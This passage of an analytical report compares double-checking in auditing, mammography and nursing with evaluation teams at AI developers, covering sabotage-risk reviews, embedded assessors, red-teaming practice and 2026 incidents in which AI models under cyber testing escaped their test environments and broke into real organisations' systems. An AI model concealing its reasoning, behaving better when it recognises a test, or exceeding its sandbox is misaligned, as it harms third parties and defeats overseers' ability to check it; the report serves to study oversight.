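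The closest counterpart at an AI developer is a testing request sent to a red team's shared inbox. Naming one person to handle it would probably get the tests started sooner. Meta's trial provides no evidence on whether that person would then search for two days or two weeks.

### Two firms auditing the same accounts

In a joint audit, two or more accounting firms audit the same company and sign a single report. This resembles requiring two evaluation teams to sign off before a release. In *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014) show with a formal model that pairing a big firm with a small one can lead to free-riding and produce less precise evidence than an audit by one firm.

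One plausible reason is that a big firm has more reputation to lose from a failed audit, so a small partner can expect it to do the searching. In Varian's total-effort case, too, the side with the higher benefit-cost ratio does the work. A developer might create a similar imbalance by pairing its main red team with two people borrowed from another department.

France has long required listed companies to have joint auditors, so researchers have compared French companies with those elsewhere. Because they can't observe undetected accounting errors, they use indirect signs such as the level of discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on management's accounting judgments. Careful auditors should keep managers from using these judgments to flatter the results. Among large companies in the Standard and Poor's 350 Europe index, discretionary accruals were about as high in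 France as in other countries. French companies may even have been more likely to report profits that just beat a benchmark, which can be a sign of manipulation.

A second auditor makes an audit more expensive. According to The CFO's *Joint audits*, French companies pay on average 34.9% more for their audits than UK companies and 61.3% more than Italian ones, after adjustments for differences between the companies and their audits. French companies with one auditor from the four largest international firms pay about a quarter more than UK companies that use one of these firms, and those with two pay about 40% more.

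The smaller premium for mixed pairs is consistent with Deng and colleagues' model, which suggests that these pairs do less work in total. But smaller firms may also charge less per hour. Higher fees also don't show that auditors search more deeply, because two firms have to coordinate and may both do the same routine tests.

The comparison between countries is seriously confounded because French companies also differ from British and Italian ones in their ownership, legal risks and accounting traditions. Comparing different pairs of auditors within France avoids some of these problems but introduces a selection problem. *Assessing France's Joint Audit Requirement* (2009) reports that companies with less family control and more dispersed ownership are more likely to choose a big audit firm, and especially likely to choose two. Any difference in the quality of their accounts may therefore be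 due to their ownership rather than their auditors.

In 2004, Denmark allowed listed companies to go from two auditors to one. According to Thinggaard and Kiertzner (2008), only 24% kept two. Most companies evidently thought the second auditor was not worth the money, but they were deciding who would inspect them. A company might drop a second auditor because it adds nothing or because it asks awkward questions. Product managers at an AI developer would have the same mixed motives if they could vote on whether to keep a second evaluation team. Because the companies chose whether to keep both auditors, later comparisons between those that did and those that didn't are hard to interpret.

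Joint auditing can also let a company take a difficult question to whichever auditor is likely to give the more convenient answer, a practice called internal opinion shopping. With two evaluation teams, a product group might ask the more lenient one whether a strange result counts as a failure. The stricter team then has less reason to investigate such results, since the other team may explain them away.

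*Mandated joint audits*, by Biswas, Lont and colleagues, notes that the UK's competition regulator has called for joint audits of the country's 350 largest listed companies. It uses the French requirement and more recent laws in other European countries to estimate the effect. When a law changes on a known date, researchers can compare the same companies before and after, which removes some of the differences between countries. But the outcome measured is the quality of the published accounts, which depends on the company's own accountants as well as on the auditors' effort.

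### Two readers for each mammogram

Breast screening provides better evidence about what a second check finds, because women's later medical records show which cancers were present. The European standard is for two readers to examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays), while US clinics normally use one.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 screening examinations between July 2013 and January 2015, all with a blinded second reader. First readers recalled 2,928 women for further tests, and 616 of them had cancer. Second readers recalled another 612 women, which added 82 cancers (a 13% increase) and 530 false alarms. About one in five of the first readers' recalls found a cancer, compared with about one in seven of the second readers' additional recalls.

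These figures show that a second reader finds cancers the first missed, but they don't rule out free-riding. The first readers always knew that someone else would examine the same images, so their results don't show how many cancers they would have found alone. If knowing this made them less careful, the study overstates the benefit of adding a second reader. A lone reader would have to find 13% more cancers than these first readers did to match the pair.

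Judging by these numbers, both readers also tend to miss the same cancers. If they were equally good and fully independent, the capture–recapture formula would put the total at about 711 cancers, and the pair would have found 98% of them. But in an earlier comparison from the Dutch screening programme, blinded pairs found only 83% of the cancers that came to light at screening or within two years. Some of the missed cancers were probably invisible on the images or had not yet developed. A third reader would not have found those either, just as another evaluation team can't find a flaw that its tests never trigger.

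The same Dutch comparison alternated monthly between blinded and non-blinded second readings, with about 43,000 to 44,500 examinations under each procedure. Pairs of readers found 83% of cancers when the second reader was blinded and 76% when not. Blinding also raised the share of women referred for further tests from 2.8% to 3.3%. The monthly alternation makes it unlikely that differences between hospitals or patients explain the result.

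A second reader who knows that the first found nothing might detect less, either by searching less carefully or by dismissing something suspicious because a colleague was not worried. The Dutch figures don't show how long readers spent on each image, so we can't tell lower effort from deference.

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* uses data on 1,119,191 women from 43 screening centres in England. When the first reader recalled a woman, a second reader who could see that decision was more likely to recall her too. Overall, hiding the first reader's decision (blinding) reduced the odds of recall by about 8% and had no clear effect on how many cancers the centres found. A larger share of recalled women had cancer with blinding (22.1%) than without it (20.6%).

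The two countries handled disagreements differently, which may explain why blinding led to more recalls in the Dutch programme and fewer in England. In the Dutch comparison, a woman had further tests whenever either reader wanted them, so an independent second opinion could only add recalls. In the English data, a third reader settled disagreements, so when the second reader simply agreed with the first reader's recall, the third reader didn't review it and more false alarms got through.

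The English figures are also a less reliable test of blinding because centres chose whether to blind their second readers, so other differences between the centres may have affected the results. AuntMinnie's *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?* reports that 12 of the 33 centres in a related English data set of 805,206 women blinded second readers. Blinding may also be incomplete, since *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that UK reporting systems allow second readers to unblind themselves.

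For an AI developer, the rule for settling disagreements between teams may matter as much as the blinding. If any team can stop a release by reporting a flaw, blinding the second team will probably expose more flaws and cause more delays. If a third group settles disagreements, blinding ensures that this group sees them. In either case, management should prevent the second team from opening the first team's report on the shared platform until the second team has finished its own evaluation.

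### Two nurses for each dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it to a patient. In an independent check, the second nurse works out and confirms the details without help from the first. In a primed check, the first nurse gives away part of the answer, such as by asking, "This is 5 milligrams of morphine, right?" The second nurse may then look for confirmation instead of errors.

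Hospitals seem to get mostly primed checks even when they ask for independent ones. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cites a study by Westbrook and colleagues (2021) in which observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent second check for 3,563 of those doses. Nurses double-checked more than 90% of the 3,563, but 3,296 of the checks were primed and only 36, about 1%, were fully independent.

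The researchers counted errors in preparing or giving the medicine, including departures from the manufacturer's instructions and hospital policy. Where the hospital required a second check, there were 72 errors per 100 doses that received one, compared with 71 per 100 doses that did not. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with the check, but this could easily have been chance. Only 231 doses had no complete second check, so the result is consistent with anything from a 35% reduction in the odds to a 21% increase.

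For another 1,577 doses, double-checking was optional, and nurses chose to do it for 416. The double-checked doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the rest, and the adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower. Perhaps nurses asked for help when they felt unsure, which would make the second check more useful. They were also more likely to double-check when they weren't multitasking. The researchers adjusted for this, but they may have missed other signs of a calm shift.

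At an AI developer, one team might prime a check by asking another to "confirm that the model refuses all 500 requests" and sending its own summary along with the transcripts. The form would have two signatures, which would satisfy a manager who measured compliance. Voluntary requests may be more valuable, because a team that has seen an odd result knows where a second look would help.

Earlier research on double-checking is limited. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* reviewed 13 studies, three of which were of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third recorded only whether nurses did the checks. Only three of the 13 studies reported whether and how they distinguished primed from independent checks.

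*Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two nurses and 2.98 with one. These rates are hundreds of times lower than those in Sydney, probably because the researchers defined and detected errors differently. A careless unit can look safe if the organisation mainly counts the mistakes that staff notice and report. Similarly, a careless evaluation team can look good if the developer judges it by the number of flaws that users later complain about.

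A randomised simulation from 2026 is the most direct test of how nurses respond to a partner. In 41 sessions, pairs of nurses from two children's hospitals prepared medicines that contained planted errors. Each pair worked both with one nurse checking and with two checking independently. A single nurse caught 66% of the errors, and two caught 78%. If the second check had been fully independent and as good as a single nurse's, the pair would have caught about 89%.

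Some errors were presumably hard for everyone to catch, which would explain part of the gap. But the researchers also found evidence of social loafing when they compared the same nurses working alone and as the first of two checkers. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26% more errors when working alone. For them, the second check brought no significant benefit, with pairs catching 67% of errors and single nurses 73%. Among more experienced nurses, pairs caught 83% of errors and single nurses 63%.

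This differs from Cymek's letter search, in which the first inspectors worked at least as hard as people working alone. Less experienced nurses may trust a partner more than their own judgment, or they may feel nervous when a colleague is watching, in which case they did worse without trying any less. The nurses also knew researchers were observing them, which may have made everyone more careful than on an ordinary ward.

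Of these studies, the simulation most closely resembles several evaluation teams looking for planted flaws, because it used trained professionals and errors known in advance. It suggests that some pairs of teams would benefit more than others. A new team working alongside an established one might need its own planted flaws to find, so that management can see what it contributes and the team learns to rely on itself.

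### When checking becomes harder for one person

These studies varied how many people checked, who was responsible, or what the second person could see. None changed one checker's costs and measured how hard the other then worked, so the models' main prediction remains untested in the field.

At the Sydney hospital, nurses' odds of doing a required second check were 50% higher at weekends than on weekdays, possibly because they were less busy and could find a colleague more easily. This suggests that people check more when checking is less burdensome. The models also predict that the first nurse might prepare a dose more carefully on a busy weekday if she expects the second check to be hasty or skipped. Comparing weekday and weekend error rates would not show whether this happens, because patients, staffing and interruptions also differ.

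In another trial, covering 28,000 code authors, Meta's engineers had their software rank less busy reviewers higher. The workload of the top-ranked reviewer fell by about 18%, but the time reviewers spent on each code change did not differ significantly. This trial changed who received the request, and did not make reviewing easier for one person while a colleague reviewed the same code.

Joint audits by a big firm and a small firm could provide a test if a new rule made work more expensive for only one of them, for example by requiring extra documentation from small firms. Researchers could then measure how the big firm's hours on the same clients changed. Total fees would not be enough, because they could rise even if the big firm did less.

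Breast screening may offer a more practical opportunity. Suppose some centres give their second readers software that marks suspicious areas, while first readers work without it and can't see the marks. Finding cancers becomes easier for the second reader only. First readers should then search less if they mainly want someone to find the cancer, and more if they mainly fear that the second reader will find one they missed. The centres could compare the change in their first readers' detection rates and reading times with the change over the same period at centres that had not yet introduced the software. First readers would have to know about the software to respond to it.

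## Interviews and company documents on evaluation teams at AI developers

AI developers publish little about how their evaluation teams work. The main evidence is an interview study, some safety reviews that Anthropic agreed to make public, and announcements and news reports about OpenAI. These sources show who checks what, what reviewers may see and what managers do with the results. None of them measures how hard a team looked for problems, or whether it put in less effort when another team joined in.

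### Red teamers in China

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work on generative AI. Only five were internal red teamers at technology companies. The others included engineers who did red teaming alongside their main job, staff of outside testing firms and five university researchers. More than half had less than a year's experience. The paper doesn't name the employers, so it is unclear whether any interviewees worked on models as powerful as those of OpenAI or Anthropic.

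The researchers recruited people through social networks and then asked them to suggest others, which can bring in people with similar complaints. The main interviews lasted 46 minutes on average. From the transcripts, they identified three problems, which they call resistance, inertia and "mediocracy".

Resistance arises when a finding would force the company to change its product. Testing usually began after the software was built, and sometimes just before release, when changes are expensive. One red teamer said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that they should let the "blue team" (the system's defenders) win, because this would save trouble later. Another described breaking into a weather-forecasting system and pausing its sensors. The leaders were furious and ordered the attacks to stop, although the defenders could not fix the weakness.

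Resistance affects both the use of findings and the effort behind them. A team has less reason to search if its findings are not acted on, as in the earlier example where management acts on only some of them. A hint from the boss also penalizes the team that finds the flaw, which makes the credit for a find negative in the two-team model. With B = 1, costs of 2 and a penalty of 0.4 for the finder, each team's diligence falls from 0.333 to 0.20, the same drop as if management ignored half of all findings. Both teams still want the flaw caught, but each would prefer that the other team catch it.

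Inertia means that red teamers find little because of how they search. One interviewee said that people who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for bugs along the same lines and become less creative. In another case, a manager told the red team to skip attacks already described online because the engineers would have fixed them. Nobody in that account seems to have checked whether they had. A team can work long hours this way and still miss a good deal, so inertia is mainly a problem of where teams direct their effort.

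Ren and colleagues use "mediocracy" to mean that a company fixes only the worst problems, typically to satisfy a regulator. An engineer at an online retailer said that her company didn't want to be the least compliant in AI safety but was content to be the second least. A company with that aim can do less whenever its competitors do less. Mediocracy mostly affects how a company uses findings, but it can also narrow the search for problems. At a social media company, four people each watched for a separate part of a list of banned words, so nobody was responsible for catching a harmful reply that used none of them.

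### Who does the work and what it costs them

The red teams in the study were often small and junior. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the blue team, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. People in that position may find it hard to push a result their seniors dislike, however much they care about it. Some red teamers also had to suggest fixes for what they found. This probably makes findings more useful, but each discovery also creates more work for the person who made it.

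Red teamers who check violent or pornographic output can also find the work distressing, and most of the interviewees' companies offered no formal psychological support. One woman said her company at first assigned mostly men to check AI-generated pornography. Men who found it distressing left or moved to other work, and managers gradually gave the task to women, whom they considered less likely to quit.

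This is the closest evidence in the interviews on how one person's effort depends on another's costs. When the work became too burdensome for some people, others did more of it, as the model of strategic substitutes predicts. But managers moved the work to the women, who did not choose to make up for their colleagues. The managers apparently judged the work's burden by who was likely to resign, and the women may have found it just as distressing as their colleagues did.

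The study also describes a tool that made searching easier for a whole team. A red teamer who needed large amounts of convincing misinformation to test a model had been collecting it from the web with scripts. He started using ChatGPT to turn each item into many variants, and his colleagues adopted the method. He said the red team then began to beat the blue team. This fits the prediction that teams catch more when searching is easier, though it is one man's account of his own idea. Most interviewees distrusted ready-made tools for automated red teaming and avoided relying on them.

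None of the published accounts describes two red teams testing the same system separately. The conflict was nearly always between the red team and the people who had built or defended the product. The study therefore helps show that management can weaken a team's stake, but it provides little evidence about free-riding.

### Anthropic's internal and external reviews

Anthropic's sabotage risk reports are closer to the case of several teams checking the same thing. Anthropic uses "sabotage" to mean harmful actions, such as corrupting safety research or hiding a weakness in computer code, that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The company writes an argument about how likely sabotage is, and its internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, both review it.

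The 2025 pilot mainly concerned Claude Opus 4. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Both reviewers agreed but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. Bowman and colleagues say that the drafting and the two reviews led to substantial revisions to their threat models and to changes that should make the model's reasoning easier to monitor. They describe these effects together, so it is hard to tell how much each reviewer contributed.

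METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives a better idea of what an outside team can add. The reviewers asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not pushed the model to make its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, look harmless. Such pressure matters because a model could learn to hide bad intentions instead of dropping them. Anthropic first replied that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

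METR's main disagreement was also about hidden reasoning. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably conceal its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might pursue a bad goal by something like instinct, without writing it down, and that the evaluations could miss this. METR still thought this was unlikely, given what it knew of earlier models and the limits of Opus 4.

The reviewers were also unimpressed by the success of Anthropic's auditing game, in which teams searched for a planted objective. They were not surprised that auditors, especially those with the training data, caught a behaviour so common and easy to trigger. They thought this was little evidence that Anthropic would notice something rarer or more sophisticated.

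An earlier version of METR's review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The final version listed 12, three of them significant, and some of those were new. Anthropic had evidently answered or fixed many of the objections, so the findings had some effect. That gives reviewers a reason to keep looking, but the counts don't show how many problems they overlooked.

### A second review that was not blinded

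METR received a draft of the internal team's review soon after starting its own, so its review was not blinded. The draft may have saved METR from repeating work and let it concentrate on what the internal team had left open. It may also have led METR to look in the same places, or to trust a part of the argument because the internal team had raised no objection. Because METR knew what the internal team had found, the overlap between the two reviews can't be used to estimate how much both missed.

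METR asked to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's answers to METR's list of assumptions, so that their accounts would be independent. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By publication, METR had managed to interview only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's answers.

In 2026, METR again saw a draft of the internal review, this time for Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), it received Anthropic's report on 11 February, asked more than two dozen questions and returned a first review two weeks later. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its main objections were that Opus 4.6 might have recognised the evaluations as tests and behaved better than it otherwise would, and that there was too little evidence of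 what the model could not do.

For that second point, Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of its staff. It reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR pointed out that five of them had originally answered otherwise. Three had thought it likely and two already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them.

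Checking only the unwelcome answers produces a bias even without pressure. Suppose each of the 16 people had a 20% chance of answering wrongly. Following up the five positive answers would correct one mistake on average and leave about two among the other 11. A head of safety who questions every report of a flaw but accepts every clean report makes the same error, and also teaches the teams that clean reports cause less trouble.

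METR also found weaknesses in the evaluations by asking questions. For instance, Anthropic had scanned its training environments for tasks that might reward a model for seeking power, but the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments. Anthropic told METR that staff had done a basic check of those environments, which largely reassured the reviewers. An outsider who sees only the overall result would have no reason to ask about the environments that weren't scanned.

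Anthropic revised its report by 3 March, and METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR released its reviews of both versions and recommends reading the first review, which shows its objections to the report as Anthropic originally sent it (METR, 2026). Publishing only the second review would have made the original argument look stronger and the outside review less useful.

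### What the reviewers could gain or lose

Publication gives both sets of reviewers a reputation to protect. The internal review of the 2025 pilot names its authors, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, and anybody can compare it with METR's. If METR found a serious error that Ziegler and Hubinger had missed, colleagues and future employers would know. The internal team's position resembles that of the first inspectors in Cymek's non-blinded experiment, who took longer over each image when they knew someone would see their marks. METR also knows that researchers elsewhere will read its review and may find what it missed.

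Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's 2026 review but did not. The only change METR made in the publication process was to reword one minor issue to reveal less about the model's training. In future, METR wants the company to have only the right to redact sensitive information. Even an unused veto can affect how hard reviewers work, because a finding that may never be published does less for their reputation.

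The timing also limited what the reviewers could achieve, because both reports covered models that Anthropic had already released. METR said it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the public had not been using it for weeks without a major incident. A serious finding could still have led Anthropic to add safeguards or withdraw the model, but reviewers who want to prevent harm have more at stake before the release decision is made.

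### One Preparedness team or several

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models could cause severe or catastrophic harm. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company had dissolved the team. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, the newspaper said that senior staff in separate teams had taken over areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

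OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson told the news outlet ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026) that it had not disbanded the team, and that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement. All of them reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety, according to the article. In both accounts, different people lead the work on different risks. The accounts differ on whether those people still form a team, which depends on things neither account describes, such as whether they share staff, tools and a budget.

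Dividing responsibility makes free-riding harder, because each team has its own area. But some dangers fall into more than one area. For example, a model might help someone break into a DNA manufacturer's computers and use them to order material for a weapon. The cybersecurity and biology teams could each leave this danger to the other.

A central team can also move people to where they are most needed. Suppose a developer has 12 weeks of testing time for three risks, and every two weeks spent on a risk halves the share of its flaws that remain undetected. Four weeks on each leaves 25% of flaws undetected. Now suppose the next model is much better at programming, so the chance of a dangerous cybersecurity flaw is 30%, compared with 10% for each other risk. If three separate teams keep four weeks each, 12.5 flaws per 100 models will go undetected. A central head who gives cybersecurity six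 weeks and the other risks three each would reduce this to 10.8.

The same head could also reassign people for worse reasons, such as a product deadline. If a central team uses one set of methods for every risk, a single flaw in those methods is more likely to affect all its evaluations. OpenAI's description allows for a compromise, in which named leaders are responsible for each risk and the head of safety can shift resources between them. Whether this works in practice would depend on how much authority and time the head of safety has.

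### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI has also begun to let outside organisations test its models and safeguards inside the company. In a first trial from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site and that they worked on devices that stayed in the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

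On 16 November, OpenAI's post *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, which it calls "embedded" assessors because they work inside the company. They are Apollo Research; METR; Transluce, which evaluates models and builds tools for understanding them; and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. OpenAI gave each organisation a separate question.

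| Assessor | Main question | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls? | Only agreed models, periods and questions |
| METR | What misbehaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that its tests and monitors missed? | One training run at first; a second assessment still under discussion |
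| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception? | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What is happening inside models during training, and how can OpenAI correct it? | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Within the agreed run, METR can choose what to look for and how, which gives it more freedom than a fixed list of tests would.

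Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six people will spend four months at OpenAI. They will investigate whether training encourages models to undermine their controls, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a smaller project, starting in early December, that gives Transluce staff access to at least one unreleased model, selected evaluations and many transcripts.

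### Limits on access and publication

In September, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised outside evaluators access like employees have. Transluce states that its access is not comparable. Its staff may ask for more during the work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Apollo's assessors may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve the company before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that employees are the people who can tell assessors what they are missing. She also noted that no assessor could read the company's internal messages.

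OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that assessors will get some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and versions of models saved during training.

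These restrictions make the assessors' work harder. Under terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, if an approved employee mentions a strange result, Apollo can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule prevents assessors from spreading rumours, but it also makes an hour of interviewing less likely to produce a publishable finding. Assessors may therefore spend more time on data that OpenAI has already selected for them.

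OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for security reasons, to protect intellectual property, or because supplying it would be technically difficult. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that the company agreed not to hide data just because it was unfavourable. Apollo may say publicly how any limits affected its conclusions, and Transluce will list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Such lists help people decide how much to trust a clean report because they show what a team was able to examine, though they don't show how carefully the team examined it.

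Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for setting different terms for each assessor. This looks a little like the experiment needed to test the theory, in which several teams face different levels of difficulty, but comparing the assessors' findings would not show how one responds to another's difficulties because their questions, time and expertise also differ.

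### Dividing the questions or duplicating them

When assessors work on separate questions, each knows that its work matters. But if Transluce overlooks a gap in the internal evaluations, no other assessor is responsible for finding it. A simple calculation shows when duplicating work would be worth the resulting loss of coverage.

Suppose each assessor has a diligence of 70% and their errors are independent. An assessor that takes a new question catches 70% of the flaws there. If it joins another assessor on an existing question, it adds only 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of the flaws. Joining is better only if the existing question covers more than about 3.3 times as much potential harm as the new one. In general, this ratio has to exceed 1/(1 − d), where d is the first assessor's diligence.

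At a diligence of 30%, the threshold is 1.4. Duplication is therefore most useful when the developer doubts that the first team is careful. If the assessors tend to miss the same flaws, as in the earlier example with easy and hard flaws, the threshold for careful teams rises from 3.3 to nearly 5. It rises further if the first team puts in less effort once there is a second team.

OpenAI's choice to divide the work among four assessors seems reasonable, given the many possible dangers. A model's attempts to undermine its own oversight might be important enough to justify duplicated work, and the agreements provide for some. Apollo will examine whether training encourages such attempts, while METR will look for many kinds of misbehaviour in one large training run. Apollo will also study whether a model's reasoning would reveal these attempts, which overlaps with METR's proposed study of OpenAI's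 monitoring. If both organisations examined some of the same transcripts without seeing each other's notes, OpenAI could compare their findings and estimate what both had missed.

All four teams depend on OpenAI for data and access, so a gap in the company's logs could leave several of them missing the same information, however they divide the questions.

The arrangement may also affect OpenAI's own teams. The people who wrote the internal alignment evaluations know that Transluce will look for gaps, so they have a reason to find them first. A team responsible for watching the large training run might instead leave the most tedious transcripts to METR. Either reaction is consistent with the models, and OpenAI could learn which occurs by comparing how its staff worked before and after the assessors arrived.

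Under the four agreements, none of the assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments, as thezvi points out. Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer assessment for early 2027 that would include how evaluation results inform model release decisions. It would be the first of these projects to examine directly whether findings change anything.

### Pay that does not depend on the release

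Clymer and colleagues worry about red teamers who own shares in the developer. An obvious remedy is to choose people who own none and whose pay doesn't depend on the release date. However, shares can give evaluators a financial reason to report flaws as well as to hide them. Suppose an evaluator has shares worth $500,000. If she reports a flaw, the delay lowers their value by 2%, or $10,000. If she keeps quiet, the flaw may cause a scandal that lowers their value by 30%, or $150,000. She does better financially by reporting the flaw if she thinks the chance of a scandal is above 6.7%.

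Share ownership therefore gives her a reason to ignore the flaws that are unlikely to come to light. A developer could remove this conflict by paying evaluators the same total amount in cash. But, like the fixed wage in Rahman's restaurant example, cash would not give them a reason to search for flaws.

Outside assessors can be more independent, but they have interests too. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Transluce hopes for broader access next year and may worry that a harsh report would make this less likely. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Goodfire's tie to OpenAI could have been much closer. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

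A developer could reduce assessors' worry about renewal by promising them several years of access, whatever they find. It could also let someone else, such as a committee of its board, choose the assessors. Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can raise disputes with the committee directly. The committee does not choose the assessors, but Transluce can reach it without going through managers who may not want to hear the findings.

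### Internal audit

Many large companies have employees who review the checks done by other employees. In the "three lines of defence" model, the people who build and run a product form the first line and are responsible for its risks. Risk and compliance specialists form the second line, which helps and challenges the first. The third line is internal audit, which reports to the board instead of to senior management on whether the other two are doing their jobs.

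Jonas Schuett's *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) argues that internal auditors could identify poor risk management, give the board a more accurate picture and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. It also warns that they slow work down, that senior management may capture them, and that they are useful only if they can recognise bad practice. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly asks developers of the riskiest models to make someone responsible for assuring an independent body, such as the board, that safety processes are adequate.

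An evaluation team would usually belong to the second line, though a team that also fixes the problems it finds, as some in China do, belongs to both the first and second. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team does part of an auditor's job when it reviews the company's safety argument. Internal auditors would check whether the evaluation teams had done what they reported, for example by reading a sample of transcripts, repeating some tests and interviewing evaluators without their managers. They would not normally look for flaws in the model themselves.

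Audits could make slackening riskier even if they covered only a small part of the work. Suppose auditors repeat one evaluation in ten and notice poor work 60% of the time. A team that slackens then has a 6% chance of being caught. If slackening saves the team 1 unit of effort, being caught has to be at least as bad as losing 16.7 units to deter it. Losing a good reputation is probably that bad for most evaluators, but auditors would have to be able to distinguish poor work from bad luck.

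A board also cannot see how much effort its auditors make, so it cannot tell whether three clean audits reflect careful work, just as the head of safety cannot tell with three clean reports. Instead of adding another layer of review, the board could test the auditors by slipping a deliberately careless evaluation into the work they examine and seeing whether they object. METR similarly recommended in its 2026 review that Anthropic red-team its own review processes, including its monitoring and its checks of code changes.

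## Incident reports from 2026 on faulty test environments

Developers rarely publish faults in their evaluation tools. In the summer of 2026, several had to explain one publicly because it had let their AI models break into other organisations' computers. The test environments belonged to Irregular, a contractor that builds and runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers. The developers that relied on this shared infrastructure were separate companies, but like teams within one company, they had to decide who would check it.

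### One contractor and four developers

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that it reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six runs, which Anthropic groups into three incidents, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the machines in Irregular's test environment had a live connection.

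Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also broken into a real website from an Irregular test (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI treats this as separate from the Hugging Face incident. Meta had a similar case (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Google then confirmed three more cases (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google had known since the end of July but saw no need to tell the public because its model had not damaged the companies.

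| Developer | Incidents in Irregular's tests | How the developer found out | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4, the earliest in January | Searched its own transcripts | 30 July; the fourth on 9 September |
| OpenAI | 1 | Notice from Irregular on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | 1 | Notice from Irregular | 5 August |
| Google | 3, all in May | Notice from Irregular in late July | 18 September |

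Anthropic did the search, and three competitors apparently benefited. Like the teams that share tools in the earlier example, each of Irregular's customers could hope that another customer or Irregular itself would test the environment.

### Who set up, checked and watched the environments

Irregular built the environments. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company explains that its engineers named a fictional target and that their background check missed a real website with the same name. In November, its chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg that the tests had run without properly configured isolation controls, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*.

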